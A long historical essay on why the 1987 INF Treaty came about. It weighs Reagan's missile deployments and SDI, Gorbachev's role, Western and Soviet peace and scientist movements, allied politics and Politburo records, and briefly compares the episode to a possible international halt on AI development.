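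SDI explains less of the treaty than the Pershings do. While Gorbachev insisted on tying an agreement on the Euromissiles to limits on SDI, the programme held up a deal. He dropped that condition in February 1987 and signed the treaty without obtaining any limit on SDI, so stopping the programme was probably not his main purpose. SDI may still have convinced him that he had to save money elsewhere.

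The American build-up also had limits. Congress funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles that the administration wanted, and Shultz later lamented that, given the political climate at home, the United States could not keep pace in building such weapons. Reagan may have been right that the American economy could outspend the Soviet one, but Congress did not always approve the spending.

### Did American pressure produce Gorbachev?

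Inboden's boldest claim is that Reagan was trying to bring someone like Gorbachev to power. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Peacemaker* (2023) quotes him describing NSDD-32, a 1982 strategy directive, as a plan to press the Soviet system on every front, partly "to produce a reformist leader." The Belfer Center's *The Peacemaker*, a summary of the book, calls Reagan's goal a "negotiated surrender," which required a Soviet leader he could negotiate with.

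Inboden is more careful than this may suggest. He writes that Gorbachev's rise "stemmed primarily from larger dynamics within the Soviet system" and that Reagan's policies also played a role. He cites one of Gorbachev's advisers, who attributed the choice of Gorbachev partly to domestic pressures and partly to Reagan's rigid position, which made the Kremlin fear falling behind. This evidence makes some American influence plausible.

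Three general secretaries had died in under three years, and Inboden himself says that there were no other obvious heirs. A leadership embarrassed by those deaths had reason to pick a healthy 54-year-old whoever was in the White House, so the choice of Gorbachev does not show that the Politburo wanted a man to make peace. Gromyko, a hardliner, put Gorbachev's name forward. Nineteen months later he was warning the Politburo against a complete reversal on the missiles, so even if he had backed Gorbachev to reach terms with Reagan, he had not expected terms like these.

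The Strategy Bridge's reviewer objects that wanting a reformer and then finding one does not prove that the strategy produced him. *The Myth of Reagan's Cold War Toughness Haunts American Foreign Policy*, in The New Republic, faults Inboden's book for relying too heavily on American sources and repeating Reagan's own version of events. Inboden acknowledges that he does not read Russian and drew on specialists for the Soviet side. American archives can show what Reagan hoped to achieve, but a claim about why the Politburo chose Gorbachev needs evidence from Moscow.

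The evidence better supports the account in Gaddis's 2004 lecture, which treats Gorbachev as a separate cause. Gaddis argues there that Reagan's strategy ended the Cold War "together with" Gorbachev's accession to power.

### The conservatives who did not want zero

Many supporters of the Western missile deployment were appalled by the 1987 agreement, a reaction that is hard to explain if governments had deployed the missiles to get rid of the SS-20s. Thatcher later wrote that she had always disliked the zero option and had gone along with it "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept." The West German government was also hostile, and the British and West German governments came round only under American pressure. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary who designed the zero option, said that even his boss, Weinberger, had resisted it in 1981 because he was afraid Moscow would accept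 it.

In the United States, the Conservative Caucus ran full-page advertisements calling the treaty appeasement. Robert Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, accused Reagan of "stuffing this treaty down the throats of our allies," and Senator Jesse Helms accused the administration of misrepresenting it. William F. Buckley, an old friend of Reagan's, protested in a private letter, and his magazine called the treaty "Reagan's suicide pact." Shultz told Reagan that the real opposition all came from Republicans.

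These reactions do not disprove the argument about bargaining, because a missile can be useful in a trade even if the people who wanted it never meant to trade it. But they do count against the idea that conservatives followed a single plan from deployment to treaty. Thatcher and many others valued American missiles in Europe apart from any use in bargaining, because the missiles tied the United States to the defence of its allies. Bush's 1992 slogan left out this quarrel within his own party.

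In *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), the historian Melvyn Leffler argues that Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons and his readiness to deal with Gorbachev mattered more than his build-up. Many of Reagan's advisers and political allies distrusted Gorbachev and exaggerated the strength of the Soviet regime, so they could hardly have believed at the time that pressure had already brought it to the point of surrender. Reagan's willingness to accept the trade was therefore as necessary as the missiles, and a president who shared those advisers' views might have deployed the Pershings and then kept them.

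### If the protests had won in 1983

On the pressure view, there would have been no treaty, or a worse one, if the movements had succeeded. Adam Garfinkle, who wrote a book on the Freeze, made this case soon after the treaty in Reason's *The Left*. He argued that Moscow refused to consider deep cuts as long as NATO's response was in doubt. A binding Freeze in May 1983 would have left hundreds of SS-20s in place before the first American missile arrived. A victory for the European marches that autumn would also have kept the American missiles out. In either case, the United States would have had nothing to trade.

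He is probably right about the treaty itself. If the West had had no Pershing IIs to remove, Gorbachev would have had to ask his generals to give up the SS-20 for nothing. A later case supports this argument. Writing in 2012, Bohlen and colleagues saw little prospect of an agreement on short-range nuclear weapons, in which Russia had a large advantage, partly because NATO had nothing comparable to the missiles of the 1980s to offer in exchange. If a campaign won an AI halt in the United States alone, Washington might likewise have less to offer Beijing in return for a Chinese halt.

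Even if the protesters had stopped the deployment, Gorbachev would presumably have come to power with the same economic troubles and the same wish for better relations with Western Europe, and he might have reduced the SS-20s on his own. He seems less likely to have scrapped all of them, and less likely still to have agreed to a treaty with inspections. Moscow's offer of autumn 1983 also shows that the prospect of deployment gave the West some leverage before any missile arrived. Washington could have explored a smaller bargain then, but only while deployment remained a credible threat.

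Garfinkle goes further and calls the movements' pressure "nothing other than counterproductive." That does not follow, because the movements failed to stop the deployment. Their governments still had missiles to trade, and protest could still make them keener to trade them. In a small example from the 1987 negotiations, Moscow offered to scrap its shorter-range missiles as well. Washington was willing to leave these out of the treaty, but the European allies would then have had to accept new American missiles to match them. According to Bohlen and colleagues, the allies did not want another domestic fight like the one over the Euromissiles, and they took the Soviet offer.

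## The case that the movements shaped both leaders

Lawrence Wittner thinks public pressure, like the pressure the European allies felt in 1987, explains much of the treaty. In Boston Review he argues that the movements made disarmament a priority for an administration that had taken office with little interest in it. Some of the pressure reached Reagan directly, through demonstrations and polls. The rest came through Congress, the NATO allies and Gorbachev, and Wittner thinks the movements had already influenced all three.

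Wittner applies the idea well beyond the 1980s. According to the Wilson Center's notice for his book *Confronting the Bomb*, he considers public opinion the critical factor in sixty years of decisions to limit or give up nuclear weapons. He also finds that the movements' peaks coincided with more vigorous arms control. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because tension between the superpowers can lead to protests and, separately, to negotiations. The case for the 1980s requires evidence of what officials feared at the time and what they did about it.

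The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf looked for such links in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998). He argued that protest can affect arms control policy through elections, through coalitions in Congress and through officials who borrow a movement's ideas. The zero option is the best-known example of officials borrowing an idea from a movement.

### A slogan becomes an offer

On the night of Reagan's announcement in November 1981, Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, spoke to Mary Kaldor, a leader of the campaign for European Nuclear Disarmament. "We got the idea from your banners," he told her with a chuckle. He meant the ones that read "No Cruise, No Pershing, No SS-20."

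Burt's joke to an activist would be weak evidence on its own, but other officials said much the same. Reagan recalled that his proposal "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe." In The Nation, David Cortright, a peace scholar who ran the American disarmament group SANE in the 1980s, reports that a senior White House counsellor called the zero option "our response to the antinuclear people" and that Weinberger traced it to antinuclear groups and political leaders in Europe. Weinberger had no wish to flatter the protesters, so his account is stronger evidence than the joke. The idea may have reached Washington through the West German government, which had also pressed for it, but Reagan was still responding to public hostility in Europe.

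At first the protests won only a propaganda gesture, since many of the officials who adopted the slogan hoped that nothing would come of it. Thomas Graham, then at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said the administration made the offer to ensure that the talks failed and the deployments went ahead. Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, told the National Security Council in 1981, "We wouldn't want a zero option even if we could have it."

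The gesture came to matter because American officials then had to defend it to the European public for years. When Gorbachev took it up in 1987, Shultz thought backing out would be "political dynamite." This is the best argument that the movements influenced the treaty's content. The administration had made an offer to calm its critics and could not easily withdraw it once Moscow accepted.

But protest did not push Washington steadily towards zero. In 1982 and early 1983 frightened allied governments proposed various alternatives, including scrapping the zero option, and in March 1983 Reagan shelved it in favour of equal numbers of missiles. The allies needed a negotiation that their voters would believe in, and cared less whether it ended with no missiles or a few hundred.

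Cortright also credits the movements with bringing the talks forward. NATO had already promised talks, but Reagan's hardliners did not want to start them soon. Weinberger told a group of Catholic bishops that the United States would not negotiate seriously until it had rearmed, which he thought would take eight years, but the talks opened in Reagan's first year. Weinberger acknowledged in his memoirs that the demonstrations had led NATO ministers to press for talks.

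### The White House against the Freeze

In the spring of 1982 the White House organised a campaign to defeat the Freeze. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that he had chaired a group with members from the CIA, the Defense and State Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the US Information Agency. He ordered them and their deputies to go to the country's fourteen largest media markets. Each had to make at least four appearances within thirty days, and in every city they had to visit a college, a drive-time radio programme, a civic group and another talk show. The effort lasted about a year.

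McFarlane was speaking in 1999, but papers from the time, many of which the historian Henry Maar found in the Reagan Library, support him. Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that the communications director, David Gergen, wrote on 28 May 1982 about a new "Public Affairs Group on Nuclear Issues" that he and McFarlane would chair. The national security adviser, William Clark, had already called the Freeze possibly the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge." On 16 April an aide named Red Cavaney warned that it would be very hard to neutralise the movement completely. He advised against deriding its supporters, because their beliefs might have strong moral roots. Another aide, James Cicconi, argued that the administration would not win over any significant part of the movement unless it adopted the language of a freeze.

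The day after Cavaney's memo, Reagan declared in a radio address that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." He told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." One memo can hardly have produced that address overnight, but Reagan and his staff had clearly settled on the same approach. Some conservatives were alarmed. Terry Dolan, who chaired a conservative political action committee, complained that July that "the 'peace' movement has co-opted the administration," rather than the reverse.

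These records leave little doubt that the White House feared the Freeze. Gergen later recalled a widespread view among his colleagues that it was "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program." The records are weaker evidence that this fear changed policy. A government can soften its language to avoid changing anything else, and Cicconi recommended the language of a freeze as a way to "win the propaganda battle." The softer tone also did not last the year. In November 1982 Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to instigate the Freeze, though Wittner notes that a declassified FBI report soon contradicted him.

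Some of the sharpest doubts about the protests' influence come from within the disarmament movement. The campaigner Timmon Wallis argues in *How Boycott and Divestment Campaigns Helped Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* that American policy on nuclear weapons did not change at all between 1981 and 1984. That is too sweeping, since the American position in the Geneva talks changed in 1983, but he is right that the build-up continued. Protest had more effect where the administration needed someone else's consent, chiefly for money from Congress and bases in Europe.

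### Congress and the MX

In *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, a review of Maar's later book on the Freeze, Cortright (2022) credits the Campaign to Stop the MX with helping to limit the programme to 50 of these ten-warhead missiles. The campaign lobbied Congress for five years alongside the Freeze. Senators who voted for the missile wanted something in return. McFarlane explained that the White House needed political support to get appropriations, and needed "an arms control policy worthy of the name" to get that support. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's last defence secretary, said in 1993 that the difficulty of deploying the MX "tended to drive the arms control process."

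The movements were not the only cause of the cuts. The MX was expensive, its planners struggled to find a basing method that would survive a Soviet attack, and many people in Utah and Nevada did not want it on their land. In October 1981, before the Freeze had become a national force, Reagan dropped the plan to move the missiles around those two states.

The MX was also a strategic missile, a type the INF Treaty did not cover. The missile's troubles gave Washington a reason to want the treaty on long-range weapons that became START, signed in 1991, but they helped the INF Treaty only indirectly. After the 1984 election, Shultz warned Reagan that Congress would not pay for important weapons "without meaningful negotiations." The administration therefore had to show progress somewhere, and by 1987 the Euromissile talks were the closest to success.

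### The allies in 1983 and 1987

West European governments pressed Washington for an agreement on the Euromissiles. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, remembered them as "scared to death" of their own publics. Weinberger recalled that as the demonstrations multiplied, more defence ministers urged Washington to do more for an agreement. The West German government told Shultz that it needed "a real negotiation" and "not just a show." At the end of 1982, Shultz warned Reagan that the allies could not withstand the pressure at home unless the United States put forward reasonable proposals. By March 1983, Reagan no longer insisted on eliminating all the missiles.

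This is the clearest case of protest changing an American negotiating position. Much of the evidence comes from Shultz, who wanted to negotiate and had reason to stress the allies' distress, but Weinberger, who argued against him, remembered the same pressure. Moscow rejected the new position, and the missiles arrived that November.

Allied opinion mattered again in the summer of 1987. West Germany owned 72 Pershing IA missiles, with a range of 720 km and warheads under American control, and Moscow wanted them eliminated. Chancellor Kohl told parliament in June that they had never been part of the negotiations. On 26 August he agreed to dismantle them if the superpowers ratified and carried out a worldwide ban. Gassert, in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, argues that Kohl was yielding to his own voters, although he appeared to be yielding to foreign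 pressure.

In September 1983, 53 per cent of West Germans polled felt anxious about threats from the East. Four years later 63 per cent thought there was no such threat, and in May 1987 only 18 per cent believed that nuclear weapons were still necessary to deter the Soviet Union. The Social Democrats, the Greens and Kohl's Liberal coalition partners could have formed a parliamentary majority for giving up the Pershing IAs. Kohl's party had lost ground in two state elections that spring. Peace groups were planning blockades for the autumn, and the prospect of another autumn like that of 1983 made Kohl and his colleagues hesitate.

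Historians disagree about who changed West German minds. Gassert reports that Jeffrey Herf credits Gorbachev, while Wittner sees a belated victory for the peace movement. Fear of the Soviet Union seems to have fallen mostly after 1985, when Gorbachev was in office and the Easter marches were shrinking, so Herf is probably right about that. But people could stop fearing the Soviet Union and still want to keep the missiles. The movement had spent years giving them reasons to want them gone, including a popular saying that the shorter the missiles, the deader the Germans. Kohl had a further motive, since he was about to receive the East German leader, Erich Honecker, on a very popular visit that Moscow could have stopped.

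### Reagan's turn before Gorbachev

On 16 January 1984, fourteen months before Gorbachev took office, Reagan gave a speech unlike most of his earlier ones on the Soviet Union. He said that the two countries had common interests, above all in avoiding war and reducing arms, and declared, "I support a zero option for all nuclear arms."

This sequence is the movements' best answer to the argument from timing, which credits the treaty to Gorbachev. If Reagan had already changed before Gorbachev took power, something else must have changed him. Cortright repeats the point in a 2025 essay for the Kroc Institute, writing that nuclear threats had given way to moderation before Gorbachev came to power.

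Jack Matlock, who wrote most of the speech, insisted that it was more than propaganda. He said he had considered what the Soviet side could accept when he drafted it. Some months earlier, when the White House recruited him to the National Security Council staff, he had learned that Reagan had decided it was time to negotiate.

Scholars who agree that Reagan changed disagree about why. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), Beth Fischer attributed the change mainly to his own fear of nuclear war, which a series of shocks in the autumn of 1983 had sharpened. One was Able Archer, a NATO exercise that November in which commanders rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, alarming some people in Moscow. Another was *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Fischer also considered the approaching election but did not think it was the main cause. Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise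 Anderson have portrayed Reagan as a lifelong opponent of nuclear weapons who needed no protesters to persuade him. Maar objects that they neglect domestic politics.

The dates help to separate these explanations.

| Date | What Reagan did | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Offered the zero option | First mass marches in Western Europe |
| April 1982 | Said a nuclear war "cannot be won" | Freeze resolution newly before Congress |
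| March 1983 | Offered equal numbers of missiles; announced SDI | Allies facing a year of protest before deployment |
| Autumn 1983 | Told Shultz he might propose abolition to Andropov | Largest European marches |
| January 1984 | Gave the conciliatory speech | First missiles in place; Able Archer two months past; election ten months away |
| September 1984 | Spoke mildly at the United Nations and received Gromyko | Mondale attacking him for never having met a Soviet leader |

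Able Archer came too late to explain the first three steps or Matlock's recruitment, though it may have added urgency in January. The film was not wholly separate from the movements, since Cortright counts it as part of the popular culture that the Freeze helped shape. Its effect on Reagan was mixed. He wrote in his diary that it had depressed him, but Wallis points out that he then resolved to do everything possible "to have a deterrent" as well as to prevent a nuclear war.

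Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, which explains how far he went in January 1984 but not why he spoke then. He talked about a nuclear-free world against his officials' advice, although a much tamer speech would have pleased the public. Wittner quotes him telling Shultz in the autumn of 1983 that if "things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue," perhaps he should go to Andropov and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Reagan was looking for a way out of a political problem, though few other politicians would have thought of this solution.

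Admirers of the build-up argue that Reagan softened because he could now negotiate from strength, as he had always said he would. The Pershings had started to arrive by January 1984, so this explains the speech well. It explains the steps of April 1982 and March 1983 less well, because Reagan took them before NATO had deployed any of the new missiles. Protest probably had the most influence on when Reagan softened, while his own convictions decided how much he offered.

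Reagan's encounter with Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician and perhaps the best-known antinuclear activist of the time, suggests how the two could interact. His daughter arranged a meeting at the White House in December 1982, and he later brought Caldicott up in National Security Council meetings on arms control. In *A Conversation with Dr. Stephanie Freeman* (Johnson, 2024), Freeman, a historian, calls such records clear proof that activism influenced the administration. But she also says that Reagan thought the Freeze would endanger the country, and that he referred to the activists because he wanted to prove the merits of peace through strength. Caldicott had not changed his mind about how to reduce nuclear weapons, though she may have made him keener to show that his approach worked.

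Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade* makes the larger claim that activists and the two leaders together shifted arms control from limiting arsenals to reducing them. This fits the European campaigners, who wanted the Euromissiles gone, better than it fits the Freeze, which first asked for a halt. In *Ideas, Influence, and Impact*, a review of the book, Colbourn (2024) notes that Freeman herself acknowledges that the causes were complex.

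### The landslide of 1984

In November 1984 Reagan won 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the Freeze. If the movement was as powerful as Wittner says, this result needs explaining.

Richard Wirthlin, who drafted Reagan's re-election plan, recalled that fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability" for Reagan. He said that in June, July and early August 1984 the campaign thought Mondale was close enough to catch up. Reagan's United Nations speech and his meeting with Gromyko followed in September. Randall Kehler, the Freeze's first national coordinator, observed that the Reagan who won in 1984 was "quite different" from the Reagan of 1980 and was promising moderation and arms talks. On this account, the movement had already changed Reagan by the time its candidate lost. Wirthlin's recollection supports this account, though the size of Reagan's victory suggests that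 very few people voted against him out of fear.

The public's fear was also partly independent of the movement. In a Gallup poll of September 1981, 70 per cent of Americans called nuclear war a real possibility. Maar cites a Newsweek poll from the following March in which 60 per cent favoured a freeze, although 43 per cent had not heard of the campaign for one. Reagan's talk of nuclear war had frightened people, and he would have had an electoral reason to reassure them even without an organised movement. The campaigners turned this general fear into a specific demand that appeared on ballots.

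Maar explains the defeat partly by the movement's own success. Politicians who wanted to benefit from its popularity adopted the Freeze and then weakened it. He argues that SDI let the White House take the campaign's momentum, because Reagan could now offer his own escape from the threat of nuclear war. This is awkward for the movements' defenders, because if the Freeze made SDI more useful to Reagan at home, it also strengthened his attachment to the programme that later blocked an agreement at Reykjavik.

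In his book, Maar says the election did the campaign "irreparable damage." Cortright finds this overstated, because SANE's membership kept growing and the lobbying in Congress continued. The Los Angeles Times' *Peace Community Is Now a Force*, published in September 1987, before the leaders signed the treaty, made an argument similar to Cortright's. Its main evidence was that two years after the election the House of Representatives had approved five arms control measures, including limits on nuclear and anti-satellite weapons tests. It conceded that activists could not claim sole credit for the agreement on the missiles.

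Reagan's actions after 1984 are the better test of his motives. He could not run again, so he had little reason to keep softening if he had done so only to win votes, yet he went further. McFarlane remembered him as eager to meet Gorbachev in Geneva in 1985, and the following year he welcomed Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons over the objections of his own officials. By then he was acting mostly on conviction, though he still needed the support of Congress and the allies.

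Wallis argues that Reagan signed the treaty partly to protect the nuclear weapons industry from the nuclear-free zone movement. By his account, this newer movement grew while the Freeze nearly collapsed after the election. Towns and cities declared themselves nuclear-free zones, and some refused contracts to companies that made nuclear weapons. Chicago joined in March 1986, and activists called a boycott of Morton Thiokol, which produced both missile parts and table salt. But Wallis admits there is no direct evidence that the divestment policies affected the industry, and he cites no official who mentioned them in connection with the treaty.

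### How Western ideas reached Moscow

The marches put no comparable pressure on Soviet leaders, who faced no elections. Western influence in Moscow depended mainly on small groups of experts. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces their contacts there over several decades. He argues that the centralised Soviet system gave outsiders few ways to be heard, but that an idea which did reach the leader could quickly become policy. In Washington, outsiders could get a hearing much more easily but had much more difficulty getting their ideas adopted.

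One such idea was "common security," the title of a 1982 report by a commission of politicians and former ministers under Olof Palme of Sweden. The commission argued that in the nuclear age neither side could make itself safe at the other's expense, so the two had to seek security together. Gorbachev's new thinking rested on nearly the same principle. The commission is a likely source, because Georgy Arbatov, who later advised Gorbachev on how to impress European opinion, had sat on it. But Arbatov had also advised Brezhnev, and the idea was available in Moscow for about three years before a leader used it, so reaching an adviser was not enough to get it adopted.

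The physicians had an even more direct route to the Soviet leadership. Yevgeny Chazov, a Soviet cardiologist who treated some of its members, and Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist, helped found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) in 1980. Members of the group, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, described what nuclear weapons would do to people and how little doctors could do for the survivors. The Soviet General Staff had largely kept its own grim findings to itself, so the physicians could tell Soviet civilians things their generals had not.

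*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is the most detailed account of such exchanges, written by three physicists who took part in them. After Reagan announced SDI, the Soviet fusion physicist Yevgeny Velikhov set up a committee of Soviet scientists against the nuclear threat. Its members wrote an open letter asking their American colleagues whether they still opposed missile defences. Frank von Hippel and Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists replied that they wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened. Regular visits followed. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, led studies that advised Moscow to rely on much cheaper countermeasures rather than copy SDI.

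Velikhov's influence depended partly on luck. In December 1984 the party's Central Committee invited him to accompany Gorbachev on a trip to Britain, and he became a close adviser afterward. Three months after the trip, Gorbachev became general secretary. Western scientists who had been cultivating Velikhov now had a friend advising the Soviet leader, which none of them could have planned. Researchers who hope to influence Chinese AI policy through their Chinese colleagues would need similar luck.

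Velikhov doubted missile defence before his exchanges with American physicists. Soviet officials had proposed space-based systems before Reagan did, and Velikhov had taken part in reviews that found their weaknesses. The exchanges probably helped by letting him tell Gorbachev that leading American scientists doubted SDI too.

Their influence is easier to see in the Soviet acceptance of inspections. At a Moscow workshop in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that scientists from both countries monitor each other's nuclear test sites to show that outsiders could verify a halt to testing. Velikhov obtained approval over a weekend. On 9 July American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. Eight months later Moscow accepted intrusive inspections for the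 INF Treaty. By then Soviet officials had watched foreigners work near a nuclear test site without disaster, though this does not prove that Gorbachev would otherwise have refused the inspections.

Gorbachev himself acknowledged a debt to the movements, telling The Washington Post in May 1988 that the new thinking "took into account and absorbed the conclusions and demands" of the public, scientists, physicians, ecologists and antiwar organisations. Wittner treats this as evidence that Gorbachev was "a movement convert." The evidence is weaker than that, because Gorbachev was speaking to an American newspaper a week before Reagan arrived in Moscow for a summit, when he could gain goodwill by praising Western peace campaigners and risked nothing. The same caution applies to his later statement, which Freeman cites, that talks with activists at a Moscow forum in February 1987 shaped his decision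 to settle the missiles separately. Still, the physicians and scientists on his list did have a known way to reach him, through people such as Chazov and Velikhov, but there is much less evidence that he took his ideas from the marchers.

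## From Reykjavik to the separate missile deal: what the records show

Gorbachev came home from Reykjavik in October 1986 insisting on the package, but by the end of February 1987 he had given it up. Notes survive of what he told the Politburo on both occasions. They are better evidence for judging the rival accounts than the memoirs or his remarks to an American newspaper about his debt to the peace movements, because they record what he said when he had a decision to make.

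### What each side offered at Reykjavik

The American delegation flew to Iceland expecting a fairly narrow meeting. Rozanne Ridgway, then assistant secretary of state for Europe and Canada, recalls in her ADST interview that Soviet messages had pointed to a discussion of intermediate-range missiles and possibly nuclear testing. At the first session, on 11 October, Gorbachev instead put forward proposals on every category of weapon. That afternoon the Americans answered with a comprehensive package they had brought with them. The two leaders talked in one room with their foreign ministers and interpreters, while Richard Perle and a colleague typed up American positions elsewhere.

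| Issue | Where the two sides stood at Reykjavik |
|---|---|
| Strategic weapons | Both accepted cuts of half |
| Intermediate-range missiles | None in Europe, and 100 warheads each elsewhere |
| British and French weapons | Moscow agreed to leave them out |
| ABM Treaty | Both discussed a promise not to withdraw for ten years |
| SDI | Gorbachev wanted research confined to the laboratory; Reagan refused |

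The leaders' proposals then went well beyond halving. Thomas Graham of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who has read the transcript, says in his summary that when Gorbachev proposed eliminating strategic missiles, Reagan proposed eliminating all ballistic missiles, and when Gorbachev suggested limiting the number of nuclear weapons, Reagan suggested having none. Ridgway says the leaders came very close to agreeing on abolition, and she thinks Reagan would have gone through with it if Gorbachev had dropped his opposition to SDI.

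Reagan and Gorbachev were much closer to abolition than their governments were. Graham thought that officials in both capitals would have sabotaged any far-reaching agreement at once. Henry Kissinger and other American visitors told Marshal Akhromeyev the following February that Congress would never have ratified one. The Soviet officers who drafted the abolition plan had not expected anyone to accept it. If the two leaders had agreed on abolition in Reykjavik, both would have faced opposition at home that they might well have failed to overcome.

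Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree because of SDI. Reagan wanted to phase out offensive weapons while building up defences, and he offered to share the technology. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share its milking machines. Ridgway thinks Gorbachev was right to be sceptical, because even if Reagan meant it, the American bureaucracy would never have handed the technology over. Gorbachev asked that SDI research stay in the laboratory, and Reagan said Congress would never fund a programme with that limit. Graham blames Perle and one or two allies for urging Reagan to hold out. Graham also says Gorbachev suggested that the laboratory "could be all of space", which is hard to reconcile with the strict limit Reagan complained of afterwards. Graham admits that he is using shorthand, which probably explains part of the discrepancy.

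Gorbachev explained his reasons to the Politburo on 14 October, two days after the summit. According to notes published by the National Security Archive, he said that a country which had offered to give up all its nuclear weapons needed complete security guarantees, and that only agreement on all the Soviet proposals would provide them. He warned the Foreign Ministry against "tricks" and insisted on "only the package". The members answered, "Correct." He also told them that the Soviet side had scored more points abroad than after the Geneva summit of 1985, and he gave Soviet propaganda a special responsibility for exploiting the result. So in October he thought standing by the package was good publicity, though four months later he expected to win publicity by abandoning it.

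### The advice to separate the missiles

Washington had been asking for a separate agreement, and Gorbachev had come close to accepting one before. In the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, a secret paper on Soviet treaty violations circulated in the administration on 17 February 1987, Reagan recalled that he and Gorbachev had undertaken in November 1985 to speed up work on an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles. He called the linkage at Reykjavik "a major step backward" and said its purpose was to kill SDI. When Gorbachev untied the package, he was partly returning to a position he had held fifteen months earlier.

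The package had also brought Gorbachev less in Western Europe than he had hoped. Ridgway recalls that the allied governments were shaken by how close the two leaders had come to removing the Euromissiles, because they saw American missiles on their soil as a guarantee that the United States would fight for them. She thinks this reaction disappointed Gorbachev, who had hoped Europeans would see him as the champion of arms control. In November 1986 the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, broke and weakened Reagan.

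Two groups of Western visitors to Moscow that February urged the Soviets to split up their arms control package. A delegation from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, arrived on the 2nd. It included Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, both former secretaries of state, the former defence secretary Harold Brown, and Jeane Kirkpatrick, who had been Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations. They met Gorbachev, Yakovlev and Akhromeyev. According to the National Security Archive's commentary on the documents, they told Akhromeyev that the package made progress impossible and that the two sides should negotiate each issue separately. Akhromeyev defended the package and doubted that the Geneva talks would achieve anything in Reagan's last two years. The visitors were not peace activists, and they also told him that abolishing nuclear weapons was a bad idea because the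 Soviet Union had the stronger conventional forces in Europe.

The second group came in the middle of the month for an international forum Gorbachev had convened, "For a Nuclear-Free World, for the Survival of Humanity". Its best-known speaker was Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile. Savranskaya and Blanton report that Sakharov and many other participants called for quick progress on arms control, even if that meant negotiating on the intermediate-range missiles separately. He also told two American scientists in private that Moscow should untie the strategic arms package too and stop letting SDI block the negotiations.

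Sakharov was therefore asking for more than Gorbachev later did. Gorbachev separated only the intermediate-range missiles from the package and kept strategic weapons tied to SDI. He was still raising that link with Shultz in April.

The Western scientists who had been visiting Moscow since the early 1980s had not all pushed for a separate missile deal, as Sakharov had. Their doubts about SDI favoured separation, since a country has little reason to hold up a treaty over a shield that will not work. But von Hippel and Stone's letter to their Soviet colleagues called the ABM Treaty the "fulcrum" on which any new limits on offensive weapons must rest, which is closer to an argument for the package than against it. Von Hippel and colleagues' 2026 account describes the successes of these contacts at length and does not list the separation of the missile deal from the package among them.

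Wittner says Gorbachev acted on the activists' advice. Frances FitzGerald, who wrote a history of SDI, credits Sakharov's speech with "breaking the spell" of the package. Savranskaya and Blanton disagree with her because the internal documents point to others, above all Alexander Yakovlev.

On 25 February Yakovlev sent Gorbachev a long memorandum analysing what Kissinger and his companions had said during their visit. The National Security Archive considers it the most powerful single argument for untying the package. Yakovlev said little about Soviet security except that the concession would not harm it. He wrote mostly about American politics, where he saw a strong right wing in the Republican Party, a president weakened by the scandal and an election approaching. Yakovlev argued that if Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons while Reagan was in office, he had to sign a separate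 one on the intermediate-range missiles as soon as possible. He added that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing, which would damage the reputation of perestroika in Europe, and that a major new initiative would offset the damage.

Documents show that information from Western visitors reached Gorbachev, but that record starts with the Kissinger delegation. Akhromeyev and Yakovlev heard much the same news from those visitors. Akhromeyev concluded that nothing could be expected in Reagan's last two years, while Yakovlev saw the same two years as a reason to hurry. The Americans supplied the information, but it still had to reach someone in Moscow who wanted a treaty.

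### The Politburo on 26 February

The Politburo met the next day, the same day as the first Soviet nuclear test in more than eighteen months. The notes appear in English in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*. Gorbachev opened by saying angrily that the Geneva talks were coming to a dead end. He wanted to invite Shultz to Moscow and to head off the "broad interpretation" of the ABM Treaty, an American reading that would have allowed tests of defences in space. He said that carrying on in Geneva as if nothing had happened bordered on "a betrayal of principles", and that if the Americans kept stalling, the Soviet side should end the current rounds and start new talks based on its own proposals.

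Gromyko, by then the Soviet head of state, suggested instead, "Maybe we should tear the SS-20s from the package." He admitted that this would be a step backwards, but said that conditions had changed and it could produce a partial agreement. He did not think the Americans had the brains to accept a comprehensive one. Yegor Ligachev, the second man in the party and later Gorbachev's best-known conservative critic, took up the idea eagerly. He argued that if they agreed to cut the missiles now, they would win now, gaining a great deal in public opinion without weakening Soviet defences.

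Gorbachev was more hesitant than either of them. He said the step most likely to impress the outside world was to untie the package and cut 1,000 of the most powerful Soviet missiles at the same time. He supported Ligachev's proposal with that addition, because he thought Western Europe would not otherwise agree to give up the Pershings. But when Ligachev asked what they would lose by taking the SS-20s out of the package, Gorbachev answered, "We need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI." Later he wondered whether they could trade the missiles for an agreement on Afghanistan. Dobrynin, who had come home from Washington to a senior party post, told him this would not work.

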